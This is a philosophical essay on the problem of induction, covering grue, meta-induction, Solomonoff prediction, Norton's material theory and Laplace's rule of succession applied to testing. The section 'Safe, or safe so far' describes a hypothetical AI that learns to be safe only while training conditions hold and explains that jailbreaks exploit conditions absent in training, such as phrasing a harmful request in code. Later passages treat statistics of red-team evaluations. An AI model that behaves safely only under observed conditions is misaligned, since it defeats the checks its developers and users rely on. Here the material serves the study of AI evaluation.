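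She faces a further problem when she has to act, because she can forecast a 62% chance that the loaf will nourish but must either eat it or leave it. Sterkenburg explains that if predictions have to be a plain yes or no, no meta-inductive learner can be sure of keeping up with the best method. She could choose at random, saying yes 62% of the time, but then the guarantee covers only her expected success, and only if events do not depend on her random choices. Schurz prefers a group of learners who divide their answers in the right proportions, which keeps the group's average success close to that of the best method, although individual members can still choose wrongly.

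### From methods back to bread

So far the theorem supports meta-induction, not the expectation that bread will nourish. In his second step, Schurz observes that inductive methods have been much more successful than rivals such as clairvoyance, so a meta-inductivist has reason to favour them. Schurz argues that this isn't circular, because the first step relied on mathematics rather than experience. Pettigrew (2024), in *Review of Gerhard Schurz Optimality Justifications*, stresses that the justification is limited to areas where induction has a good record. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, extends the approach from single predictions to general claims.

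Sterkenburg thinks this second step needs a stronger premise. Induction might have the best record of any single method while its many rivals together still had most of the weight. The record supports following induction only if its lead is so large that the learner's forecast nearly matches induction's. Even then, he argues, the result would justify following induction only for now, since its lead might disappear later. He still thinks this may be as close to a justification of induction as anyone can get.

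In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) argues that the second step doesn't justify following induction even for now. A method could agree with the inductivist about every loaf so far but predict that tomorrow's will be poisonous. Such a method turns the restricted law that troubled Foster into a way of making predictions. It has the same record as the inductivist's method, so the learner must give the two equal weight. If she has no other advisers, she will forecast a 50% chance that tomorrow's loaf will nourish her.

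Schurz would exclude such methods as needlessly complicated, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce their predictions. Bakshi replies that expecting simple methods to do better already assumes something about the world. This seems right. The theorem holds whichever advisers the learner starts with, but what she should expect from tomorrow's loaf can depend entirely on whom she included, and the advisers' past success cannot settle that choice.

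Meta-induction may not be the only way to repair Reichenbach's argument. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, thinks there is one other. At present, though, the pragmatic approach most securely establishes a policy of consulting the available methods and giving more weight to those that have done better. This policy is useful and does not assume that nature is uniform, but it does not show that tomorrow's loaf will probably nourish anyone.

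### Why certainty does not return

If the more ambitious answers all succeed, then every event has a cause, a permanent law best explains why past loaves were wholesome, and induction is reliable. A person could then reasonably be very confident that the loaf on her table is wholesome too. But she has seen only its outside, and none of these answers rules out ergot in the grain. Even a reliable method makes some mistakes, and it might be wrong about this loaf. A complete answer to Hume would therefore restore what Locke called judgement, but she would still have to eat the loaf to find out whether it was wholesome.

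## Why tested cases do not by themselves pick out the rule

The rule that bread nourishes people only until midnight tonight fits every loaf anyone has eaten. Foster and Schurz each wanted to exclude rules like it, and neither could do so without assuming something about the world. Any set of test results fits many rules that disagree about the untested cases, so anyone making a prediction needs a reason besides the results to choose one rule over the others.

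### Goodman's grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using his invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same stones are instances of two rules, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue.

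The two rules agree about every emerald examined before 2100 and disagree about all the rest. If all emeralds are grue, the first new one that someone examines on New Year's Day 2100 will be blue. No stone has to change colour for this to happen. The blue ones would have been blue underground all along, and miners would simply not have reached any of them yet. (Jewellers call a stone an emerald only if it is green, which makes the first rule trifling in Locke's sense. Goodman's example needs a definition that leaves colour out, such as one based on crystal structure.)

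As with the bread, more instances do not help us decide between the rules. Someone who starts out thinking the green rule a thousand times more probable than the grue rule should still think so after examining a million green emeralds, because both rules predict every one of them.

Goodman replied to the objection that "grue" is a trick word because its definition mentions a date. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if first examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

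Grue also causes trouble for Hume's uniformity principle. If the emeralds of 2100 resemble today's in being green, they differ from today's in not being grue. So even someone who grants the principle has to decide which resemblances to rely on. Goodman called a property projectible if its presence in observed cases supports expecting it in others, and he wanted to know what makes some properties projectible and others not. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us reason to think other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think the other men there are third sons.

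### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's own answer relies on how people have used the words. When two conflicting rules fit the evidence equally well, he recommends the one with the better entrenched words. "Green" is well entrenched because people have used it in a great many predictions, and nobody has used "grue" that way. He was trying to describe which inductions people accept, not to prove that those inductions will succeed. But somebody who wants to know what colour the emeralds of 2100 will be may reasonably ask why the history of a word should matter, since the same advice would tell us to expect blue stones if our ancestors had spoken of grue and bleen.

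Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that Goodman's answer fails even on its own terms, because facts about which words are entrenched are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature. People have applied the word "green" only to things they examined before 2100, and everything they have done with it fits the theory that it means grue. If that theory were true, grue would be the entrenched property.

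Another American philosopher, W. V. Quine, looked for the difference in nature and in ourselves rather than in the history of words. He thought that green emeralds belong to a natural kind, a group of things that really are alike, and that grue emeralds do not. In *Natural Kinds* (1969) he argues that everyone is born with some standard of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without such a standard no animal could form a habit, because "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different". Quine attributes this sense of similarity to natural selection, at least so far as it has led to successful expectations. He adds that in science people later replace it with standards that depend on theories.

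Quine used kinds to deal with another puzzle. A green leaf is a non-black thing that is not a raven, so it seems to support the rule that all non-black things are non-ravens. That rule is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black", so the leaf seems to support that claim too. Quine replied that non-ravens, unlike ravens, do not form a kind, so "non-raven" is no more projectible than "grue".

Natural selection can explain why people group things by green, but it gives them no reason to expect that the grouping will keep working. A creature that sorted things by grue would have behaved just like one that sorted them by green in every generation so far, and would have survived just as often. A biologist might object, with good reason, that such a creature would need some way to link its vision to the date, but this objection relies on a great deal of earlier induction about eyes.

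It is also unclear how to tell which groups are natural kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, many philosophers take the chemical elements to be the paradigm examples. But there is no universal account of natural kinds, as Norton (2003) points out in *A Material Theory of Induction*. In practice, scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories, and they reached those theories by induction. A list of kinds would still not show how strong any particular induction was.

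### Counting the rules that fit

Grue might seem to be an isolated curiosity, but simple counting shows how many such rules there are. Suppose a program accepts ten possible inputs and behaves either correctly or wrongly on each. An engineer has tested inputs 1 to 7, and the program behaved correctly every time. A function, in the mathematical sense, assigns one output to each input, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions assign "correct" or "wrong" to the ten inputs. The tests leave eight of them:

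| Function | Inputs 1 to 7 | Input 8 | Input 9 | Input 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| B | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| C | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| D | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| E | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| F | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| G | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| H | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

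At each of inputs 8, 9 and 10, four of the eight functions give "correct" and four give "wrong". If the engineer predicts "correct" for all three, she will be right three times if A is the true function, twice if it is B, C or E, once if it is D, F or G, and never if it is H. Her average across the eight functions is 1.5 out of three. A colleague who predicts "wrong" for all three also averages 1.5, and so does one who tosses a coin. Testing inputs 8 and 9 would not help with input 10, because two functions would remain, one giving "correct" for it and the other "wrong".

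Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* tested inputs, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the tests, because a function can take any of *k* values at each of the *n* − *m* untested inputs. Each possible output at a given untested input occurs in the same number of these functions, *k*^(*n*−*m*−1). Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems, because a learner that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others.

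Their own example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, numbered from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Nearly everyone will guess that each number goes to itself, so that 0 goes to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three results, and they include

*x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11),

where the arithmetic wraps round after 18, as a clock's does after 12. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the formula agrees with all three results, yet it sends 0 to 9.

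A statistician might advise choosing from a small family of functions, since a large family will contain something that fits any results at all. This is sound advice, but it doesn't determine which small family to choose. The straight-line functions, which include the natural guess, form a family of 361 members. Adding each of them to *x*³ − 4*x*² gives another family of the same size, which includes the strange formula. The second family looks rigged, but any explanation of why will rely on a preference that the three results did not supply. A preference for lines and low powers of *x* would also badly mislead a learner faced with the rule "round down to the nearest ten", which most people would also call simple.

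A preference like this is an inductive bias, an assumption that doesn't come from the data and leads a learner to choose one rule among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, says a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning algorithm has such biases, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

### A good record at choosing rules

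The engineer could defend her bias by pointing to its record. She says that she has worked on twenty programs like this one, and that each time the simplest function that fitted her tests turned out to be the true one. She takes this as a reason to trust her bias with the twenty-first.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to this defence. Each program can be treated as a single input to a larger function, whose output is the complete function for that program. There are 1,024 possible outputs. The engineer has tested 20 inputs and wants to predict the output for the next. By the same arithmetic, each of the 1,024 possible outputs occurs in equally many of the larger functions that fit her record. Some of those functions are grue-like rules about rules, on which simple rules succeed for twenty programs and fail for the twenty-first. The result is a numerical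 version of Hume's argument that a record of successful inductions cannot justify induction without circularity.

An appeal to evolution runs into the same problem, because selection cannot supply a bias that the original population lacked. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes some function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. On three successive days the environment presents the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and each day only the creatures that return the input unchanged survive. Whether the survivors do better than chance on the fourth day depends entirely on the original population. If it contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 would give the right answer to a new input. If creatures that compute simple functions were more common from the start, the survivors might do much better.

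### What the count assumes

None of this shows that testing is useless. The theorem counts functions, and the count gives a probability only if we assume that all 1,024 functions are equally likely. That assumption is strong, because it treats each of the ten outputs as the toss of a separate fair coin. Anyone who made it would learn nothing about the output for input 8 from the other outputs, because she would already have assumed that they were unconnected.

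Suppose the engineer instead gives a probability of one quarter to the program's always behaving correctly, gives one quarter to its always behaving wrongly, and spreads the remaining half evenly over the 1,024 functions. Under the even spread, seven correct results in a row have only a 1 in 128 chance. After seeing seven correct results, she should therefore be about 99% confident that the program will handle input 8 correctly. Her tests strongly support a prediction once she allows that a single cause may govern all ten inputs.

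But she could have given that initial probability of one quarter to "correct for inputs 1 to 7 and wrong afterwards". The same calculation would then make her about 99% confident that the program will fail on input 8. According to Sterkenburg, philosophers who interpret probability as degree of belief commonly hold that inductive reasoning is justified only relative to assumptions of this kind. The count supports that view, since the test results give no reason to prefer one starting point to another. It does not show that all starting points are equally good.

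### Short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues think one starting point is better than the rest. They begin from a method that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor assigns a weight to every computer program that could be producing the data. The initial weight halves with each additional binary digit in the program's length, and the predictor then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the data well. A program that outputs "green" for ever can be very short. A program for grue has to store the date, and if this takes 20 more digits, it gets about a millionth of the green program's weight.

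However, the length of a program depends on the language. On a computer with a built-in test for grue and bleen, the program for green would have to store the date. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and they add that any assignment of probabilities counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. So they recommend favouring what is accessible rather than what is simple in some absolute sense. A person who wants the text of *Hamlet* could be given all of it, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or just the title if there is a copy on the shelf. How much she needs depends on what she already has. They call everything she already has her "information vantage point", and count a prediction method as accessible if a short program could produce it from there. A method with next year's football results written into it is not accessible, so nobody needs to worry about predicting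 less accurately than it does.

Their main theorem compares Solomonoff's predictor, working from a given vantage point, with any rival on any sequence of data. The predictor's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a fixed constant. Loss is measured in bits, and a forecaster loses one bit whenever she gives a 50% chance to what then happens. If the rival's program is 20 digits long, then, apart from the constant, Solomonoff's predictor never loses more than 20 bits more than the rival, however long the sequence. A further theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create the missing information from nothing.

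This resembles Schurz's approach, which Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge as an inspiration. They promise only that no realistic alternative will be much better than Solomonoff's predictor, not that it will be right. If the emeralds of 2100 turn out to be blue, the predictor will be badly wrong about the first few, and so will everyone without special information about them.

Sterkenburg is sceptical about claims for Solomonoff's method, partly because its predictions depend on the choice of computer. Two versions of the predictor based on different computers can assign the same sequence probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. He also finds it unclear what the preference for short programs contributes. Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns every pattern that a computer could generate because it gives some weight to all of them, and this explanation doesn't involve simplicity.

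Sterkenburg's most serious objection is that nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. Putnam showed that for any predictor a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence on which that predictor never does better than chance. A predictor that learns every computable pattern must therefore be uncomputable. People can approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but they have to stop at some point and make a prediction. If they use a computable procedure to decide when to stop, the result is no longer universal. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

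Ebtekar and colleagues agree that their ideal is uncomputable and offer it as a standard for judging real learners. They deal with the choice of computer by counting every language the observer knows as part of her vantage point. This is reasonable for an observer who wants to use everything she knows, but it makes the preference for green depend on what she already knows, much as Goodman made it depend on her language, and she learned most of that by earlier inductions. They also concede that the theorem covers only probabilistic forecasts; it fails for yes-or-no predictions.

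Real learning systems may have roughly the recommended bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical settings. In a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible settings produce behaviour that a much narrower network could also produce. Trying settings at random until the network fits the data therefore tends to yield a comparatively simple rule. It is still unknown whether this extends to a preference for all short programs.

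### Safe, or safe so far

Ebtekar and colleagues also give a version of grue for AI. Developers train a system by rewarding safe answers, and they expect it to be safe when people use it. For any condition that holds throughout training but not afterwards, an answer is "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every answer the developers rewarded for being safe was also saferous, so the training fits both descriptions equally well. But a system that learned to be saferous will give dangerous answers after training.

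Grue is a philosopher's invention, but conditions of the saferous sort do occur. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that an AI system does what its developers trained it to refuse. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks work by introducing a condition that was absent in training. For example, if every harmful request in training was in ordinary prose, the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in ordinary prose" fit the training equally well, and a user can find out which rule the system learned by putting a harmful request in code.

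Like the count, the example does not show that a system is as likely to be saferous as safe, since that depends on the bias of the learning method. But developers may not share that bias, and they cannot discover it by counting how many safe answers they rewarded. Image classifiers often tell water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. A person who saw the same photographs would probably learn about the birds, because she already knows that a duck standing on grass is still a duck. Ebtekar and colleagues propose asking what an ideal predictor would conclude from the same photographs. If it would make the same mistake, the data are at fault, and developers should add the information that makes the right answer seem obvious to the developers themselves.

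### Mill's question

If the number of tests is a poor guide to how far their results extend, something else must explain why some inductions are so much better than others. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill observed in *A System of Logic* (1843) that when a careful chemist announces the properties of a new substance, people accept after a single experiment that other samples will have them too. Yet all the black crows seen since the world began would not outweigh one good witness who reported a grey crow from an unexplored region. Mill thought that whoever could explain why one instance is enough in the first case, when thousands are not in the second, "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients".

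Norton's answer starts from two inferences with the same form. Some samples of bismuth, a metallic element, melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The inference about wax is weak, but the one about bismuth is so secure that textbooks report the melting points of elements from measurements on a few samples. No rule of the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's" can explain this difference, because both inferences follow it. Adding that the A's must be uniform doesn't help, unless someone can explain what "uniform" means without simply describing the cases in which the rule works.

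According to Norton, the two inductions differ because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which have no such uniformity. On his material theory of induction, every good induction depends on a fact of this kind about its own subject matter, and no rule of induction holds everywhere. That fact also determines how strong the induction is. Norton writes "generally" because there are exceptions such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points.

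Norton's theory fits the history of chemistry well. He observes that before Lavoisier and the chemistry of the late eighteenth century, it was hard to know which properties were likely to be the same in all samples of a substance. The chemists Locke describes had met this difficulty with their parcels of sulphur. Once chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, a few measurements could support conclusions that many measurements could not support before. This was because chemists had learned more about substances, not because they had learned a new rule of reasoning.

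The theory also changes what a tester should do to reduce her risk of error. If she doubts the figure for wax, she would do better to find out what the candles are made of, and whether other waxes are made of the same thing, than to melt another thousand candles from the same shop. In the extreme case, the licensing fact is strong enough that the conclusion follows deductively. If all samples of an element melt at exactly the same temperature, one measurement gives the melting point of every sample. Norton stresses that there is no trick in this, since whoever accepted the licensing fact had already taken the risk of error. So Mill's chemist could rely on one experiment because of what earlier chemists had found out about other substances.

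Emeralds fit the theory too. Mineralogists know a good deal about what makes a crystal green, and they know of nothing that would make its colour depend on when someone first looks at it. That is why nobody takes the grue rule seriously, but only people who already know something about crystals have this reason to reject it.

### Where the first licence came from

Norton thinks his theory also avoids Hume's problem, because if induction has no general rule, nobody has to justify one. A chemist defending her conclusion about bismuth cites the uniformity of elements. If someone challenges that, she cites the experiments that support it and the further facts that made those experiments relevant. Scientists ordinarily give reasons this way, and Norton sees nothing fanciful or obviously endless in it.

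Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, asks how the process began. His argument runs as follows:

1. On Norton's theory, a person can learn something by induction only if she already knows a fact that licenses the induction.
2. Consider the moment just before anyone had learned anything by induction. People then knew only what they had observed, what they could know without experience, and what followed deductively from these.
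3. The licensing fact for the first induction had to be among the things they knew.
4. But a licensing fact has to connect observed cases with unobserved ones, and nothing they knew could do that.
5. So the first induction had no licence, and neither did any later one that depended on it.

Kelly supports step 4 by noting that people learned all of Norton's own examples of licensing facts, such as the uniformity of elements, partly by induction. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, similarly objects that Norton's local inductions must involve general principles, which themselves need support. The uniformity of elements is one such principle, since it covers every element and not just bismuth.

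Norton might deny step 1. He writes that licensing facts justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. But elsewhere in the same article he says that she must already know the fact, and Kelly holds him to this requirement. Kelly argues that if the fact only had to be true, defenders of general rules could say the same about their rules, and Hume's problem would trouble nobody. The view that the fact only has to be true would be close to reliabilism.

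Norton's first reply was that the chain of reasons might end harmlessly, perhaps in a large number of plain facts of experience that together support something grander. In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (2014), he argues instead that the objection assumes an "unsustainable, hierarchical empiricism", in which all knowledge is built up in layers from bare observation. If knowledge has no bottom layer, there was no first induction of the kind Kelly describes. Kelly has some sympathy with this, and admits that there may never have been a time when people had knowledge but none of it came from induction, though he thinks Norton's theory requires one.

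Giving up the layers removes the puzzle about the first induction, but it does not answer Hume. Beliefs that support one another can all be wrong, and a community could in principle have a complete science of grue things, with grue facts licensing grue inductions. Kelly does not think this is a reason to reject Norton's theory. He remarks that a theory of perception can be good without refuting people who doubt that there is an external world.

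## How much confidence a run of passed tests can support

Norton's chemist can rely on one measurement because she knows that samples of an element are alike. An engineer who has run a new program a hundred times without a failure may know nothing comparable about the program. If she has only the count to go on, how confident should she be that the next run will succeed? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known answer in 1774.

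### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's answer depends on two assumptions. The first is that every run has the same unknown chance of passing, independently of the others. The second is that, before testing, the engineer thinks every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence a prior, and this one a uniform prior.

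A game with random numbers satisfies both assumptions. Pick a number at random between 0 and 1 and call it the bar. For each run, pick another number in the same way, and count the run as a pass if its number is below the bar. If the bar happens to be 0.8, each run has an 80% chance of passing. The rule then follows by counting:

1. The first *n* runs all pass exactly when the bar is the highest of *n* + 1 random numbers. Each of those numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so this has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1).
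2. By the same reasoning, the first *n* + *m* runs all pass with a chance of 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
3. Dividing 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next *m* runs all pass, given that the first *n* did. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
4. When *m* is 1, this becomes (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the rule of succession.

After 100 passes in 100 runs, the engineer should therefore be about 99% (101/102) confident that the next run will pass. Before any runs, the rule gives even odds of a pass.

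Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He put the dawn of history 5,000 years back, which gave him 1,826,213 sunrises and odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. The rule is for people who know nothing relevant except the count, and nobody is in that position about the sun. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes Laplace's remark that the number would be "incomparably greater" for anyone who understood what regulates days and seasons. Many readers found the odds absurdly low and blamed the rule. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), many of his critics ignored this remark.

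### Why no run of passes made a law probable

The rule gives much lower probabilities to many future runs all passing. After 100 passes, the chance that the next hundred runs all pass is 101/201, or about 50%. For the next thousand it is about 9%, and it approaches zero as the number of future runs grows without limit. So the engineer can be 99% sure that the next run will pass while giving zero probability to the claim that the program always passes.

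This happens because the uniform prior spreads the engineer's belief over infinitely many possible values of the chance, so the single value 1, at which the program never fails, gets a probability of zero. Evidence changes her belief in a hypothesis by multiplying its odds, so odds of zero stay at zero however many tests the program passes.

Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty in the twentieth century. He wanted a logic of induction that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis, and he described a family of rules for predicting the next case, including Laplace's. His critics pointed out that all of these rules give zero probability to a universal law about infinitely many things. That is awkward for a logic of science, because it gives the best-tested law of physics the same probability as a law somebody has just made up. Carnap replied that people rarely need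 the whole law. An engineer building a bridge relies on the laws of mechanics only for that bridge and its lifetime. This is a fair point about the bridge, but it doesn't explain why a hundred passed tests should give the engineer only even odds that the next hundred will all pass.

Harold Jeffreys said that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1921 he and Dorothy Wrinch had proposed giving the law itself a prior probability above zero. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, credit the biologist Haldane with turning this into a specific rule in 1932. Suppose the engineer starts with even odds that the program always passes, and spreads the other half of her belief uniformly over the possible pass rates, as Laplace did. If the program always passes, *n* passes are certain. Otherwise, their probability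 is 1/(*n* + 1). So *n* passes multiply the odds that the program always passes by *n* + 1, and after 100 passes the probability has risen from 50% to about 99%.

| After 100 passes, the chance that these all pass | Uniform prior | Half the prior on "always passes" |
|---|---|---|
| The next run | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| The next 100 runs | 50.2% | 99.5% |
| The next 1,000 runs | 9.2% | 99.1% |
| All future runs | 0% | 99.0% |

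The engineer has seen the same hundred passes in both columns, so the enormous difference in the lower rows comes entirely from what she believed beforehand. If she had started by giving the law a one-in-a-million chance, the passes would still have multiplied its odds by 101, but only to about one in 10,000.

Being neutral does not settle the matter for her, because there are several ways to be neutral. If she puts a uniform prior on the chance that one run passes, she should give the first run even odds of passing. She could just as reasonably put a uniform prior on the chance that two runs in a row both pass, and then she should give the first run a two-thirds chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a prior that reason alone can determine.

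The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had worked out most of this by 1847. He calculated that after 100 cases that were all alike, the odds were 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being like them. He described the probability that such a pattern would continue, calculated this way, as a minimum for someone who knew only the count, and said that other knowledge could raise it. For example, if someone believes that uniform laws govern nature, the first instance of something new counts for as much as many instances would without that belief.

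### Exchangeability

Laplace assumed that each run has the same unknown chance of passing. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that someone who doubts that loaves or programs have such a chance can get the same results if the order of the cases makes no difference to the probability she gives them. Such cases are called exchangeable. If one of three loaves is bad, she must think it equally likely to be the first, second or third she eats.

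De Finetti proved that if she regards an endless series of loaves as exchangeable, her probabilities match those of someone who thinks each loaf has the same unknown chance of being wholesome and has some prior over that chance. Under mild conditions, the more loaves she eats, the closer her forecast for the next one gets to the proportion that were wholesome. For a finite series the match is approximate, but it is good when the loaves she considers are a small part of a longer exchangeable series.

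The calculation relies on Hume's uniformity principle through its assumption of exchangeability. Exchangeability covers untested cases as well as tested ones, so anyone who accepts it has already agreed to treat tomorrow's loaves like yesterday's. A person who thinks bread will turn poisonous at midnight does not accept it, because she thinks a hundred wholesome loaves followed by a hundred poisonous ones is far more likely than the reverse order. Her probabilities follow every rule of the probability calculus, and the theorem gives her no reason to change them.

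The assumption of exchangeability can also fail for ordinary reasons. The workshop that hammered its tin in July should not treat January's pieces as exchangeable with July's. It could treat the pieces within each month as exchangeable, and then decide how much it can infer about one group from the other. De Finetti also studied this weaker assumption, which he called partial exchangeability.

Mathematics provides an extreme case. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number *n* above 1, at least half the numbers up to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every *n* up to 906,150,256 and false for the next one. Applying Laplace's rule to that run would have given a chance of about one in 900 million that the next number would fail. But people had checked the numbers in order from the smallest, rather than drawing them at random from all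 the whole numbers, so all the unchecked numbers were larger than any they had tested.

Even when cases are exchangeable, a pass may not raise the tester's confidence that the next case will pass. If she knows only that exactly one of two lumps is brittle, the lumps are exchangeable, but seeing one flatten makes her certain that the other will crack. If she treats a program's outputs as independent tosses of a fair coin, they are also exchangeable, but her prior puts all its weight on a one-half chance of passing, so no run of passes can change her confidence in the next output.

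### Does probability theory answer Hume?

Wagenmakers and colleagues write that de Finetti's theorem "gives a solution to Hume's problem of induction". The theorem does show that a person who regards past and future cases as exchangeable, and whose prior is not dogmatic, must learn from experience to keep her beliefs consistent. That rules out one kind of sceptic, who accepts exchangeability but does not change her expectations after ten thousand wholesome loaves.

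Hume's sceptic can refuse to accept exchangeability, and de Finetti would not have called her irrational. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) explains that he did not regard exchangeability as a demand of rationality, and that he thought rules like Laplace's were justified only relative to the assumptions someone brings to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that empirical assumptions enter through the prior, in which case the calculation clarifies what the uniformity principle could mean but does not prove it.

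*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) concludes that the problem of induction is "only displaced, not resolved". This seems right, although the work's remark that probabilistic induction can never confirm a law is true only of priors like Laplace's, as Haldane's calculation shows. The displacement is still useful, because an engineer who writes down a prior has to say which cases she thinks are alike and how probable she thought a perfect program was before testing. Her colleagues can then dispute those judgements, which are more specific than the vague principle Hume left people with, that nature is uniform.

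### The rule of three

An engineer who doesn't want to choose a prior can ask which failure rates would make her clean record surprising. If a program fails with probability *p* on each run, independently, then *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is about *e*⁻³, or 0.05. So after *n* passes and no failures, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

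After a thousand tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, so the program could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. That is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the results, not the most likely one. By Laplace's rule, the expected number of failures in a million uses is about a thousand.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. It does not by itself mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on a prior. With Laplace's uniform prior, it is close to 95%. But if the engineer knows that 99 out of 100 programs from this supplier fail once in every hundred runs, she should be less confident after 300 clean tests than the rule of three suggests.

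The rule works well for common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests in which people try to get harmful answers out of an AI system. If the system gives such answers to 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to make a clean result less than 5% likely. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. Kaur also examines how well a clean result on 520 prompts distinguishes a harm rate from one half as large. Such a result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those rates.

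Even a failure can be reassuring here. A rate of 1% would usually produce about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing exactly one favours the rate of 0.5% by about 7 to 1. (The one answer does prove that the system can produce harmful output, which no number of clean results could disprove.)

Kaur's analysis also suggests that a testing budget is better spent on attacks that distinguish unsafe systems from safe ones than on more prompts of the same kind. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt favours safety by 9 to 1. A system would have to pass about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide the same evidence if unsafe systems failed 0.1% of them and safe systems failed 0.05%. If the attack succeeded against 90% of both kinds, its failure would reveal nothing about which kind was being tested. The attack is informative because its two success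 rates differ, and a tester has to know something about safe and unsafe systems to estimate that difference.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators have long asked that catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. The demand is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at this rate would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). But nobody can show by testing in advance that a system meets it.

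Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated the testing time needed for a slightly different target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. An engineer would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure if she tested one copy, or 114 years if she ran 10,000 copies at once. One failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system met the target would take 30 billion hours without a failure, or about 3.4 million years for one copy.

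According to Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer who has seen a program run for *t* hours without failing, and who has no other relevant beliefs, should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. This is the continuous version of Laplace's even odds on the next hundred runs after a hundred passes. On this basis, she would have to observe a billion hours without failure before she could expect a billion more.

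Removing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while the remaining ones cause failures less often and take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so after each repair the engineer needs another long run without failures before she can trust the program as much as before.

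She can add evidence from outside the test. If her company's methods have produced an ultra-reliable program every time, she should be more confident in the next one. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that the rule of succession applies here too. After five successes in five projects, it gives the sixth a 6/7 chance of success, which leaves a 14% chance that the program is not ultra-reliable.

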